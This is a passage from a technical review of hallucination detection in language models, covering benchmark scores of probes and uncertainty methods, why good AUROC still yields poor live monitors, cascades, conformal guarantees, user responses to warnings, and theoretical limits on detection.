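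A detector can also perform unevenly without any distribution shift. In the OpenHalDet test suite, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models. For each dataset, they used 60% of the examples to train a separate version of each detector that needed training, and tested it on another 20%. These conditions are favourable because each trained detector is tested on the kind of material it learned from.

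The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. This version of SelfCheckGPT uses a small model to recognise contradictions. CCS looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores.

| Detector (access) | Questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (black-box) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
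| SelfCheckGPT (black-box) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity (gray-box) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy (gray-box) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CCS (white-box) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA (white-box) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

SAPLMA has the highest score in every column of the table, but its scores range from 0.67 to 0.93, and on summaries by the smaller Llama 3.2 3B its score drops to 0.57. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries from any of the four models.

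More access to a model did not guarantee better detection. On Llama 3.2 3B, black-box, gray-box and white-box methods each averaged about 0.66. The choice of method mattered far more. Among the white-box detectors on that model, a probe called MIND averaged 0.75 and CCS averaged 0.57.

In tests by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy's average score ranged from 0.58 to 0.62 across the four models, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature*. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten, used a different model to compare their meanings, and included tasks such as programming, where grouping answers by meaning is harder. On trivia questions, semantic entropy scored higher, from 0.71 to 0.79.

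Some of OpenHalDet's scores are also higher than a live monitor would achieve. Li and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high or a low value indicated hallucination, so no detector could score below 0.5. The right direction can change, however. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's measure of variation in the hidden states scored 0.27, because the model repeated popular myths consistently and low variation therefore indicated hallucination. Reversing the measure would give 0.73, but an operator without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

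Small test sets add uncertainty. When asked to judge its own code, Llama 3.2 3B achieved an AUROC of 0.87 on one programming dataset, but the test had only 33 examples, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 0.97.

### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

Two studies tested a probe called SAPLMA on RAGTruth, but their experiments differed, so the scores of 0.78 in one and 0.46 in the other, PARALLAX, don't necessarily conflict.

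| | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | New ones, written by the model whose hidden states the probe reads | The collection's original ones, presumably written by other models |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini | Human experts |
| Training | 60% of the examples | 400 examples |
| SAPLMA classifier | Small neural network | Linear probe |

Results probably depend on whether a model is probed on its own answers or on another system's. Hussain and Kantarcioglu probed Llama 3.3 70B using RAGTruth, whose human-labelled answers existed before that model was released. Its hidden states could therefore show how it processed another system's text, but not how certain that system had been when writing it. Li and colleagues probed each model on its own answers, which may preserve more information about the model's certainty.

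This can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues' small readers scored 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth answers that other models had written. But those readers learned from up to 72,000 labelled examples. DRIFT had 400 examples to fit weights for 49,164 numbers, which makes it easy to find patterns that exist only in the training data.

The labels may widen the gap between a detector's performance on its own tests and its performance elsewhere. When the same judge labels both the training and the test answers, a probe can score higher by learning that judge's tendencies, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the judge and the reference answers and are not certified by humans.

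The mix of tasks may also matter. If Li and colleagues combined RAGTruth's three tasks, some of the 0.78 could come from recognising the task, which alone scored 0.71 in Dubanowska and colleagues' test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 500 examples as news and question answering, which suggests that they left out the structured data and, with it, the easiest shortcut.

Detectors with the same name can use different methods. MIND was designed to learn without human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu followed that approach, and their version scored 0.51 on RAGTruth. Li and colleagues trained their version on labelled answers, and it scored 0.63 to 0.84, depending on the model.

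The two results are therefore compatible, but neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Both teams also trained and tested the probe on examples from the same collection, so neither score shows how well the probe would work on unfamiliar material.

### Detectors that expect a certain error rate

Training also teaches a detector how common errors are. Huang and Lane tested seven detectors that compare a text with a source and, unlike probes, do not use hidden states. Their benchmark has 6,461 examples from six tasks, including translation and biographies. For four parts of the benchmark, the table shows the F1 scores for marking the exact hallucinated passages and the share of words that people marked as hallucinated.

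| | RAGTruth summaries | Zhou summaries | RAGTruth questions | Mu-SHROOM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked as hallucinated | 3% | 47% | 4% | 33% |
| Detector trained on RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Detector trained on PsiloQA | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The first detector was trained on RAGTruth, where hallucinated passages are rare, and it flagged little in other collections even when they contained many errors. In PsiloQA, 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination. The detector trained on it flagged errors almost everywhere, so it did well on collections with many errors and badly on RAGTruth.

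Differences in the data explain some of these gaps. The Zhou summaries come from systems older than today's language models and contain unusual mistakes, and each group of annotators had its own rules about how much text to mark. But when Huang and Lane compared the rates directly, the RAGTruth detector's predicted error rate stayed close to the rate in its training data on every set of summaries, whatever the true rate. So if an operator updates the underlying model and the new version makes fewer mistakes, a detector trained on the old version's answers may keep flagging at the old rate.

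GPT-5-mini was not trained on any of these collections, and its results varied least across tasks. Letting it reason before answering raised its average F1 from 0.43 to 0.50. A general model with a good prompt may be a safer choice for unfamiliar material, but it needs a source text and time to reason. At an F1 of 0.50, it also still misses many errors or flags many correct passages.

### Where probes do transfer

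Some probes have worked on datasets they were not trained on. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained their version of DRIFT on one of four question collections and tested it on the others. Most scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. For this test they fixed the layer in advance instead of choosing the best one for each dataset, so these scores are more realistic than their main ones.

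The four collections were similar, however. Three consist of factual questions with short answers, the fourth is multiple choice, and the model (Qwen2.5-7B) had to answer all of them from memory. A detector that has learned to recognise obscure subjects in one trivia collection could therefore also work on another. It would be less useful for a summary, where the model is given the facts and the error lies in how it reports them.

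Obeso and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, since their probes also worked on medical and mathematical answers and on text from other models. Singh and colleagues' readers lost some accuracy on a collection outside their training data but stayed well above chance. Both teams trained on large, varied sets of examples, whereas the probes that failed completely had mostly learned from a single collection. Variety in the training data may therefore help, but no study has yet tested this while holding the model, labels and method constant.

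Retraining is more practical for an operator with a narrow task. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best scores with about 250 labelled examples. A hospital that uses one model to summarise one type of record could collect that many, and would also learn whether the detector works on those records. The operator of a public chatbot can't do this for every kind of request, and without labelled examples it can't tell which requests the detector handles badly.

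## Why does a good detection score still give a poor monitor?

Even a detector that kept its AUROC on live traffic could make a poor monitor, because AUROC does not account for the threshold an operator chooses or the base rate.

### How many alarms are right

On long answers, the best probes by Obeso and colleagues have an AUROC of about 0.90 and find roughly 70% of hallucinated entities, such as names and dates, at a 10% false positive rate. Suppose a monitor with these rates checks 1,000 entities, of which 5% are hallucinated. It flags 35 of the 50 hallucinated entities but also 95 of the 950 others, so only 27% of the entities it flags are hallucinated. If a better model hallucinates only 1% of its entities and the monitor's rates stay the same, that share falls to 7%.

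| | 5% hallucinated | 1% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 35 | 7 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Missed hallucinations | 15 | 3 |
| Precision | 27% | 7% |

The better model makes far fewer errors, but its users see almost as many alarms, with about 14 false ones for each correct one. The monitor still provides some information, since only 1.7% of unflagged entities are wrong, compared with the 5% base rate.

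As the base rate falls, a detector keeps its precision only if its false positive rate falls about as fast. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which attacks fall from 1% to 0.1% of interactions. Precision drops from 48% to 8%, and only a tenfold cut in the false positive rate restores it. For 90% of the hallucination monitor's flags to be correct while it still finds 70% of errors, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.4% at the 5% base rate and 0.08% at 1%.

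Slower checks have the same problem. At a 5% base rate, the web-search system that Obeso and colleagues used to label their data would raise about 150 false alarms for every 40 correct ones.

Test sets often hide this because so many of the answers in them are wrong. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports 85% precision for a detector with an AUROC of only 0.69. Three quarters of the test answers were wrong, so even random flags would have been right 75% of the time. The detector flagged 57% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same flagging rates would give a precision of 9%.

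A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.96 but found only 64% of its targets at a threshold chosen to keep false positives below 5%. AUROC also counts performance at thresholds no operator would use, such as those that would flag half of all sound statements.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 raised 12 false alarms for each correct one when attacks made up 2% of cases. Several detectors also flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so their precision depended on how many of the harmless cases were difficult. A hallucination monitor could likewise flag true but obscure facts more often than familiar ones.

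### False alarms in one long answer

A biography might contain 40 entities, two of them hallucinated. With the same rates, the monitor would flag an average of 1.4 of the two errors and 3.8 of the 38 sound entities. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of no false alarm anywhere in the answer is:

0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.018, or about 2%

Almost every long answer would therefore contain a false alarm, even if it had no errors. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.3% for nine in ten such answers to have no false alarms.

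The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that reacts to unfamiliar subjects will tend to flag many entities in the same answer. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in answers about familiar subjects and 18% in answers about obscure ones, and answers are split equally between the two. The average is still 10%, but 23% of answers now have no false alarm. Nearly all of these are about familiar subjects, while answers about obscure ones average almost seven false alarms each.

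Correlation also affects the monitor's chance of finding at least one of the two hallucinations. If it has a 70% chance of detecting each, the chance of finding at least one is 91% when the detections are independent, but 70% when it always finds both or neither.

### What to do after a flag

An operator also has to decide what happens when the monitor flags something, and each option has a cost.

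| Response | Added delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Almost none | Users lose correct answers |
| Rewrite the passage | Time to write and recheck it | The new version may replace correct text with an error |
| Retrieve a source | Often several seconds per claim | More computation, and the search may find nothing |
| Warn the reader | Almost none | The reader has to check the claim |
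| Send it to a person | Minutes or longer | Staff time |

Blocking flagged answers can make a model less useful. Obeso and colleagues found that their probe removed most of a model's wrong answers but also about half of its right ones. Human review takes time. If each check took two minutes, reviewing the 130 alarms in the first example would take over four hours, or about seven minutes for each error found. At the 1% base rate, each error found would take 30 minutes.

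*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) proposes that a system repair claims the evidence does not support. If a claim's status is unknown, the system should instead look for a source, ask the user a question, decline to answer or pass the claim to a person. The choice depends partly on how harmful and how reversible a mistake would be, so a doubtful drug dose might go to a pharmacist while a doubtful film release date gets a warning. The paper also points out that a system can appear reliable by escalating almost everything, so tests should also measure the workload it creates.

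Streaming makes these choices harder because the software can't take back text that someone has already read or copied, but it can briefly delay showing it. In Obeso and colleagues' data, 90% of labelled passages were no longer than 13 tokens. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a delay of about a quarter of a second would let a probe finish scoring most entities before they appear. For a claim check that takes eight seconds, the software would have to hold back 400 tokens, which is more than many whole answers contain.

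Stopping at the first alarm isn't practical for long answers. At a 10% false positive rate, the first false alarm would come, on average, at about the tenth correct entity, so most biographies would end early.

### How people respond to warnings

Warnings are easy to add, but they help only if readers use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

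People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%). Showing scores for reasoning steps made people check less often, and they clicked a supplied link on 32% of questions instead of 56%. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The scores may be part of the reason, since models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and a better detector might have helped more.

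*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults saw a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. They rated answers marked as high confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5). Participants saw a single screenshot and had nothing to decide, so the effect could differ in real use.

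Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that the effect is weak partly because people interpret "confidence" differently. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean how much of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. False reassurance also reduced trust. After participants in the experiment learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell further if they had seen a high-confidence mark.

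General disclaimers may do even less. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnoses. The students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when they saw the usual warning and 15.3% when they did not. But they were already sceptical of the advice, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it.

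The 2026 review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. It draws on a 400-person experiment that compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighted words and advice that only implied the answer. Making advice harder to follow can reduce reliance on it, but doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. Warren and colleagues cite a similar result, in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

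None of these experiments followed people through months of frequent alarms. The closest evidence comes from hospital software that warns clinicians about drug interactions or reminds them about tests and vaccines. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

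Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders, although they could test only six new reminders. The number of alerts and how often they repeat may therefore matter more than how long people have used the system. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, still calls alert fatigue the central challenge for decision support software. It reports that ranking alerts by severity, or learning which ones to suppress, has shown promise only in single-site studies.

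Hospital alerts differ from flags in a chatbot's text, which readers can ignore without clicking anything. Even so, the biography in the earlier example would contain about five flags, most of them false, and readers would have good reason to start ignoring them.

### Choosing a threshold for each use

The best replies to these problems accept that no single threshold suits every use. If a detector gives a reliable probability p that a statement is false, and the operator can put a cost on each kind of mistake, the monitor should flag the statement when:

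p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

If missing a wrong drug dose is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any dose with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for film trivia, the threshold is 50%. An operator can also check only the statements that matter most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that this can raise precision if errors or attacks are more common among those statements.

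The rule depends on p being a real probability, and many detector scores are not. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* describes its score as useful only for ranking. An operator can convert scores to probabilities with labelled examples, but the conversion may stop working when the questions or the model change. A threshold chosen for a target rate can also fail to achieve that rate on new data. One of the detectors for hijacked agents found 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to find 80%.

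### Sending doubtful cases to a better check

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and sends only doubtful cases to a more expensive one. If c is the cost of each check and β is the share of cases it passes on, the average cost per case is:

cost = c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

A cascade, which runs a first check on every case and sends only some cases to further checks, can't cost more than running every check on every case. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a first check based on token probabilities sent 43% of cases to later checks, and the cascade cost about 72% as much as running all the detectors. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that sending 10% of cases to an expensive detector preserved most of its accuracy on one dataset, but the trade-off worsened quickly as more cases were sent.

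Cascades are good at removing false alarms. In the first example, the first monitor would send 130 of the 1,000 entities to the second check. If that check were perfect, users would see 35 correct alarms and no false ones. But the 15 hallucinations that the first monitor missed would still reach users. Lowering the first monitor's threshold would catch more of them, but it would also send more accurate statements to the second check, which takes more compute.

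Real second checks are not perfect. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade that sent 30% of claims from a cheap checker to a frontier model. The cascade cost 61 times as much as the cheap checker alone, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 23% to 19%, though the statistical evidence for this drop was borderline.

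Combining detectors can improve recall if they miss different errors. Two detectors that each find 70% of hallucinations would find 91% together if their misses were independent, but the second would add nothing if it missed the same ones as the first. Several uncertainty measures can miss the errors that a model repeats confidently, so their misses on these errors are probably not independent. Flagging an output when either detector flags it would also raise the false positive rate, from 10% for each detector to 19% for the pair if their false alarms were independent.

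An operator may not notice the errors a cascade misses. In experiments reported in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), the measured error rate stayed at 3% while the true rate reached 32%. The system used the same lightweight checker to accept answers, retrain the model and measure the error rate, so the measured rate left out errors the checker couldn't detect. The paper recommends regularly checking a small sample of answers against independent, correct labels.

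### Guarantees from conformal methods

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that removes doubtful claims from an answer. The method starts with a calibration set of prompts and answers, with each claim in the answers labelled true or false. A scoring program rates how likely each claim is to be true. For each prompt, the method finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true.

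Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts, and the operator wants at least 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. The method sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at this position, rounded up if necessary:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

Here n is the number of calibration prompts and α is the permitted error rate. The system then removes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the 90th threshold. If the new prompt comes from the same mix as the calibration prompts, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall at any of 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th threshold, in which case the system removes every false claim.

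The guarantee holds even if the scoring program is poor, but the system must then remove many true claims. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. The guarantee is also an average over prompts. If nine tenths of prompts are common ones and the filter succeeds on 94% of them, it can succeed on only 54% of the rest and still reach 90% overall.

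The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Chen and colleagues violated this assumption by calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 and testing on claims from smaller open models. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. This share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

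Changes to the software can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested a conformal method that returns a set of options for each multiple-choice question and is meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the temperature, which controls how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

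When calibration and use had the same settings, the sets included the right option 90.2% of the time across eight small models on a difficult test. When only the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the lowest result was 50.8%. Other combinations of models, questions and settings showed milder effects, and some sets included the right option more often than guaranteed. One remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most conservative threshold. The guarantee then holds for each of those settings, but the sets are larger and less informative.

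That remedy doesn't cover a setting nobody tested or a change in what users ask. Live traffic changes with the news, new groups of users and model updates. An operator can recalibrate on recent answers, but only after someone has checked which claims in them were true, and by then users have already read the answers.

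## Does theory rule out a perfect hallucination detector?

Conformal methods need people to label claims as true or false before they can guarantee anything. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector usually can't avoid the need for labels by learning what is true from accurate text alone, even with unlimited time and computing power. It also proves that labelled false statements make detection possible. Both results use an unusually strict definition of detection, which limits what they imply for a monitor.

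### Detection as a game

The proofs come from the theory of language learning, where a "language" is a set of statements. One language, K, contains every true statement. The detector isn't given K, but it has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates for K, and it can look up whether a particular candidate contains a particular statement. Another set, G, contains everything the language model might produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

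An adversary chooses K and G, then reveals true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the detector can check whether particular statements are in G, and must then decide whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdict is always right from some point on, however late.

In an example by Karbasi and colleagues, the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and K is the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because 3, 9 and 15 are odd. The detector has to classify both models correctly when the only examples it is given are even numbers, such as 10, 4, 22 and 2.

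### Why detection is as hard as identifying the truth

The main theorem is that a detector exists for a list of candidates if and only if some program can identify K from the same examples. After each example, the program guesses which candidate is K, and it must eventually settle on the right one. E. Mark Gold introduced this problem in 1967.

Suppose a program can identify K. After t examples, the detector takes the program's current guess and checks the first t entries in a list of all possible statements. If any of them is in G but not in the guessed language, the detector reports a hallucination. Its verdict stays right once the guess has settled on K and the detector has reached the model's first false statement in the list. If the model makes no false statements, the verdict is right as soon as the guess settles.

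Suppose a detector exists. To identify K, a program takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a true statement it has seen. This test never removes a candidate that contains all of K plus some false statements. The program therefore also runs a copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, treating that candidate as a model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain K plus false statements, and it accepts K. The program guesses the first candidate that passes both tests, and this guess eventually settles on K.

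### When true examples are not enough

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly when identification is possible. Every candidate language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements such that no smaller candidate inside it contains all of them. Without one, a learner that guesses too large a language may never discover its mistake, because every true statement it sees also fits the larger language.

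A detector does exist for the multiples, contrary to what Karbasi and colleagues say. The number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers, because the only other candidate that contains it is the set of all whole numbers, which is larger. A learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. After seeing 10, 4, 22 and 2, it would settle on the even numbers and never change its guess again.

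The theorem still holds, and a different list of candidates shows how detection can fail. One candidate is the set of all whole numbers, and each of the others leaves out a single number. If the model produces every number, it hallucinates unless K is the full set.

The adversary reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on, leaving out 1. If this continued forever, K would be the set without 1, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, the adversary reveals 1 and starts leaving out another number that has not yet appeared. The detector must eventually report a hallucination again, and the cycle repeats. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model never hallucinated, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely many times.

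Many natural collections fail for a similar reason. If a collection includes an infinite language and all its finite subsets, any tell-tale proposed for the infinite language is itself a smaller language in the collection, so it cannot serve as a tell-tale. Even the collection of regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, fails for this reason.

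### What labelled false statements add

In the second theorem, the adversary must reveal every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection then works for every numbered list of candidates. The detector checks whether G contains any statement labelled false so far, and reports a hallucination if it does. This works because any false statement the model can make will eventually appear with its label.

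Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with human feedback, but the support is limited. Their detector recognises a false statement only after someone has labelled that exact statement, whereas a real monitor has to judge new ones. A single wrong label can also make it fail permanently, because if a true statement is labelled false and the model can produce it, the detector will never stop reporting that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether another method could handle labelling errors, and how many labelled false statements a detector needs.

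Other extra information can help too. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) attach notes to true examples, much as programmers add comments to code, and prove that this makes identification possible for any numbered list. In *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026), they reduce each example's notes to one of two colours, provided that every candidate is infinite. Whenever one candidate contains another, some statement is red in the smaller and blue in the larger, so the learner can tell from its colour which of the two to reject.

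Charikar and colleagues discuss only identification, but an identifier can serve as a detector, so these colours would also make detection possible. However, whoever adds the colours must already know which candidate is true.

### How much this limits a real monitor

Some of the theoretical model's simplifications favour the detector, which makes the impossibility result stronger. The detector has unlimited time and error-free examples, every statement is clearly true or false, and there are no prompts to deal with. Karbasi and colleagues argue that if detection fails under these conditions, it should be even harder in practice.

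The result is also less relevant because the detector evaluates the whole model, and a single false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination. Every current chatbot is already known to hallucinate by that standard, so the detector would add no information.

In the same framework, however, detection is possible for a single statement. A detector can flag the statement until it appears among the true examples, and then clear it. This is right in the limit for any list of candidates, because a true statement eventually appears and a false one never does. But there is no limit on how long a true statement can take to appear, so the detector is no use to someone waiting for an answer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a monitor for single answers, though the framework doesn't provide a practical way to build one.

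The definition also allows no errors in the limit, but a monitor that missed 1% of hallucinations and rarely raised false alarms would still be very useful. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the share of false statements exceeds a threshold. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) relaxes the no-errors requirement for programs that generate statements, but its theorems do not cover detection. The paper proves that for some collections, no generator can eventually stop making errors, but a generator's error rate can still shrink towards zero.

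True examples can also carry more information than the number example suggests. A text that gives 1783 as the year the composer died also rules out every other year. Suppose the possible statements include the opposite of each one, and exactly one of each pair is true. Then no candidate set of true statements can contain another, because adding a statement would mean removing its opposite. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and a detector can learn from true text alone. But the text must eventually include the true statement from every pair, and models often hallucinate about facts that appear in their training text once or not at all.

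Later summaries sometimes omit these conditions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes detection from correct examples alone as "provably impossible", but the theorem applies only to collections that fail Angluin's condition.

### Two worlds that look the same

A simpler argument applies directly to single answers. Suppose the only book about the composer gives 1781 as the year of death. In one possible world, the book is right. In another, the composer died in 1783 and the author made a mistake. If the training text and all the random choices in training are the same in both worlds, so is the resulting model, including its answers, token probabilities and hidden states. Let r stand for everything a detector observes about the model, and g for the rule that turns it into a score:

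score in world 1 = g(r) = score in world 2

The detector gives the same result in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them. *SIFT* (2026) proves a result of this form for the related problem of telling whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A more powerful detector doesn't help, and neither do more observations of the same kind. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue similarly that many different worlds could have produced the same training text, so the text alone can't show how much a model hallucinates.

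This argument rules out certainty, but a detector could still be useful. If such books give the right year 95% of the time, a detector could learn to report a 5% risk of error, though it could not identify which books were wrong. Checking an outside source could help identify them. For example, a burial record from 1783 would be evidence for the second world.

In practice, true and false answers seldom look identical to a detector, but they can look similar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a consistency check had an AUROC of about 0.84 for hallucinations that relied only weakly on what the model had learned about the subject, but about 0.62 for those that used much the same recall process as true facts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that detection scores such as perplexity and entropy were more closely related to whether an answer stayed the same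 across prompts than to whether it was correct.

Misleading patterns in the training data can have the same effect. If nearly all composers with Italian surnames in the training text were born in Italy, a model may be just as confident when it wrongly gives Italy as the birthplace of one born in Vienna. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves that, for a class of models simpler than language models, no fixed confidence threshold can detect errors where such correlations are strong.

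### Avoiding hallucinations is a different problem

Several well-known theorems ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating, not whether anyone can detect it when it does. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if the information it generates with a given probability makes up about the same share of real text. If unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, then with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

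hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √n

Suppose the number of training documents, n, is one million, half the facts appear only once, miscalibration is 0.05, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The model must then hallucinate in at least 44% of its statements of this kind.

Kalai and Vempala note that this does not make hallucination inevitable, because developers can reduce it after pretraining, though doing so makes the model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava show in the same framework that even an uncalibrated model will very probably hallucinate if it makes statements absent from its training data, and that more data alone can't prevent it.

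Yet someone who had the training text could easily detect these hallucinations. In this framework the text contains only facts, so flagging every statement absent from it would catch every hallucination. False alarms would be rare because an unseen statement is very unlikely to be true. However, real training text contains errors, and a real model can correctly work out things that nobody wrote down, so this method would flag some correct statements.

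Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue differently in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They list every model of some kind, such as all models that run within a certain time limit, and then define a "truth" that contradicts each model on at least one question. The table illustrates this with three models and yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
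| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The truth is defined as the opposite of each answer in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. With more than two possible answers, a similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. But Xu and colleagues choose this truth to make the models fail, and it doesn't have to resemble any real subject. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to models that use outside knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

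Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a million words, but people hardly ever type one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. The amount could be enormous, because they assume nothing about how the answers to different prompts are related, so the data would have to cover nearly every likely prompt.

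Avoiding hallucinations can be easier than detecting them. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that for every numbered list of infinite languages, a program can eventually generate only new, true statements. In the example where K may lack one number, the program can always write a number higher than any it has seen or written. It will write the missing number at most once, without having to identify it. However, the program also leaves out many true statements, which a chatbot can't do if a user asks about one of them.

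A chatbot can decline to answer instead, but it then has to detect its own likely errors. Unless it does this very well, it will also withhold many correct answers. This happened with the probe by Obeso and colleagues and in the simulations in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

### Statements that no program can judge

Theory rules out a detector that judges every possible statement correctly. A language model can state that a program will eventually stop, or that it will run forever. A detector that always judged such statements correctly would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that using a second language model to find and correct errors can't eliminate them, because Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to that model too. But the second model's errors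 could also be rare.

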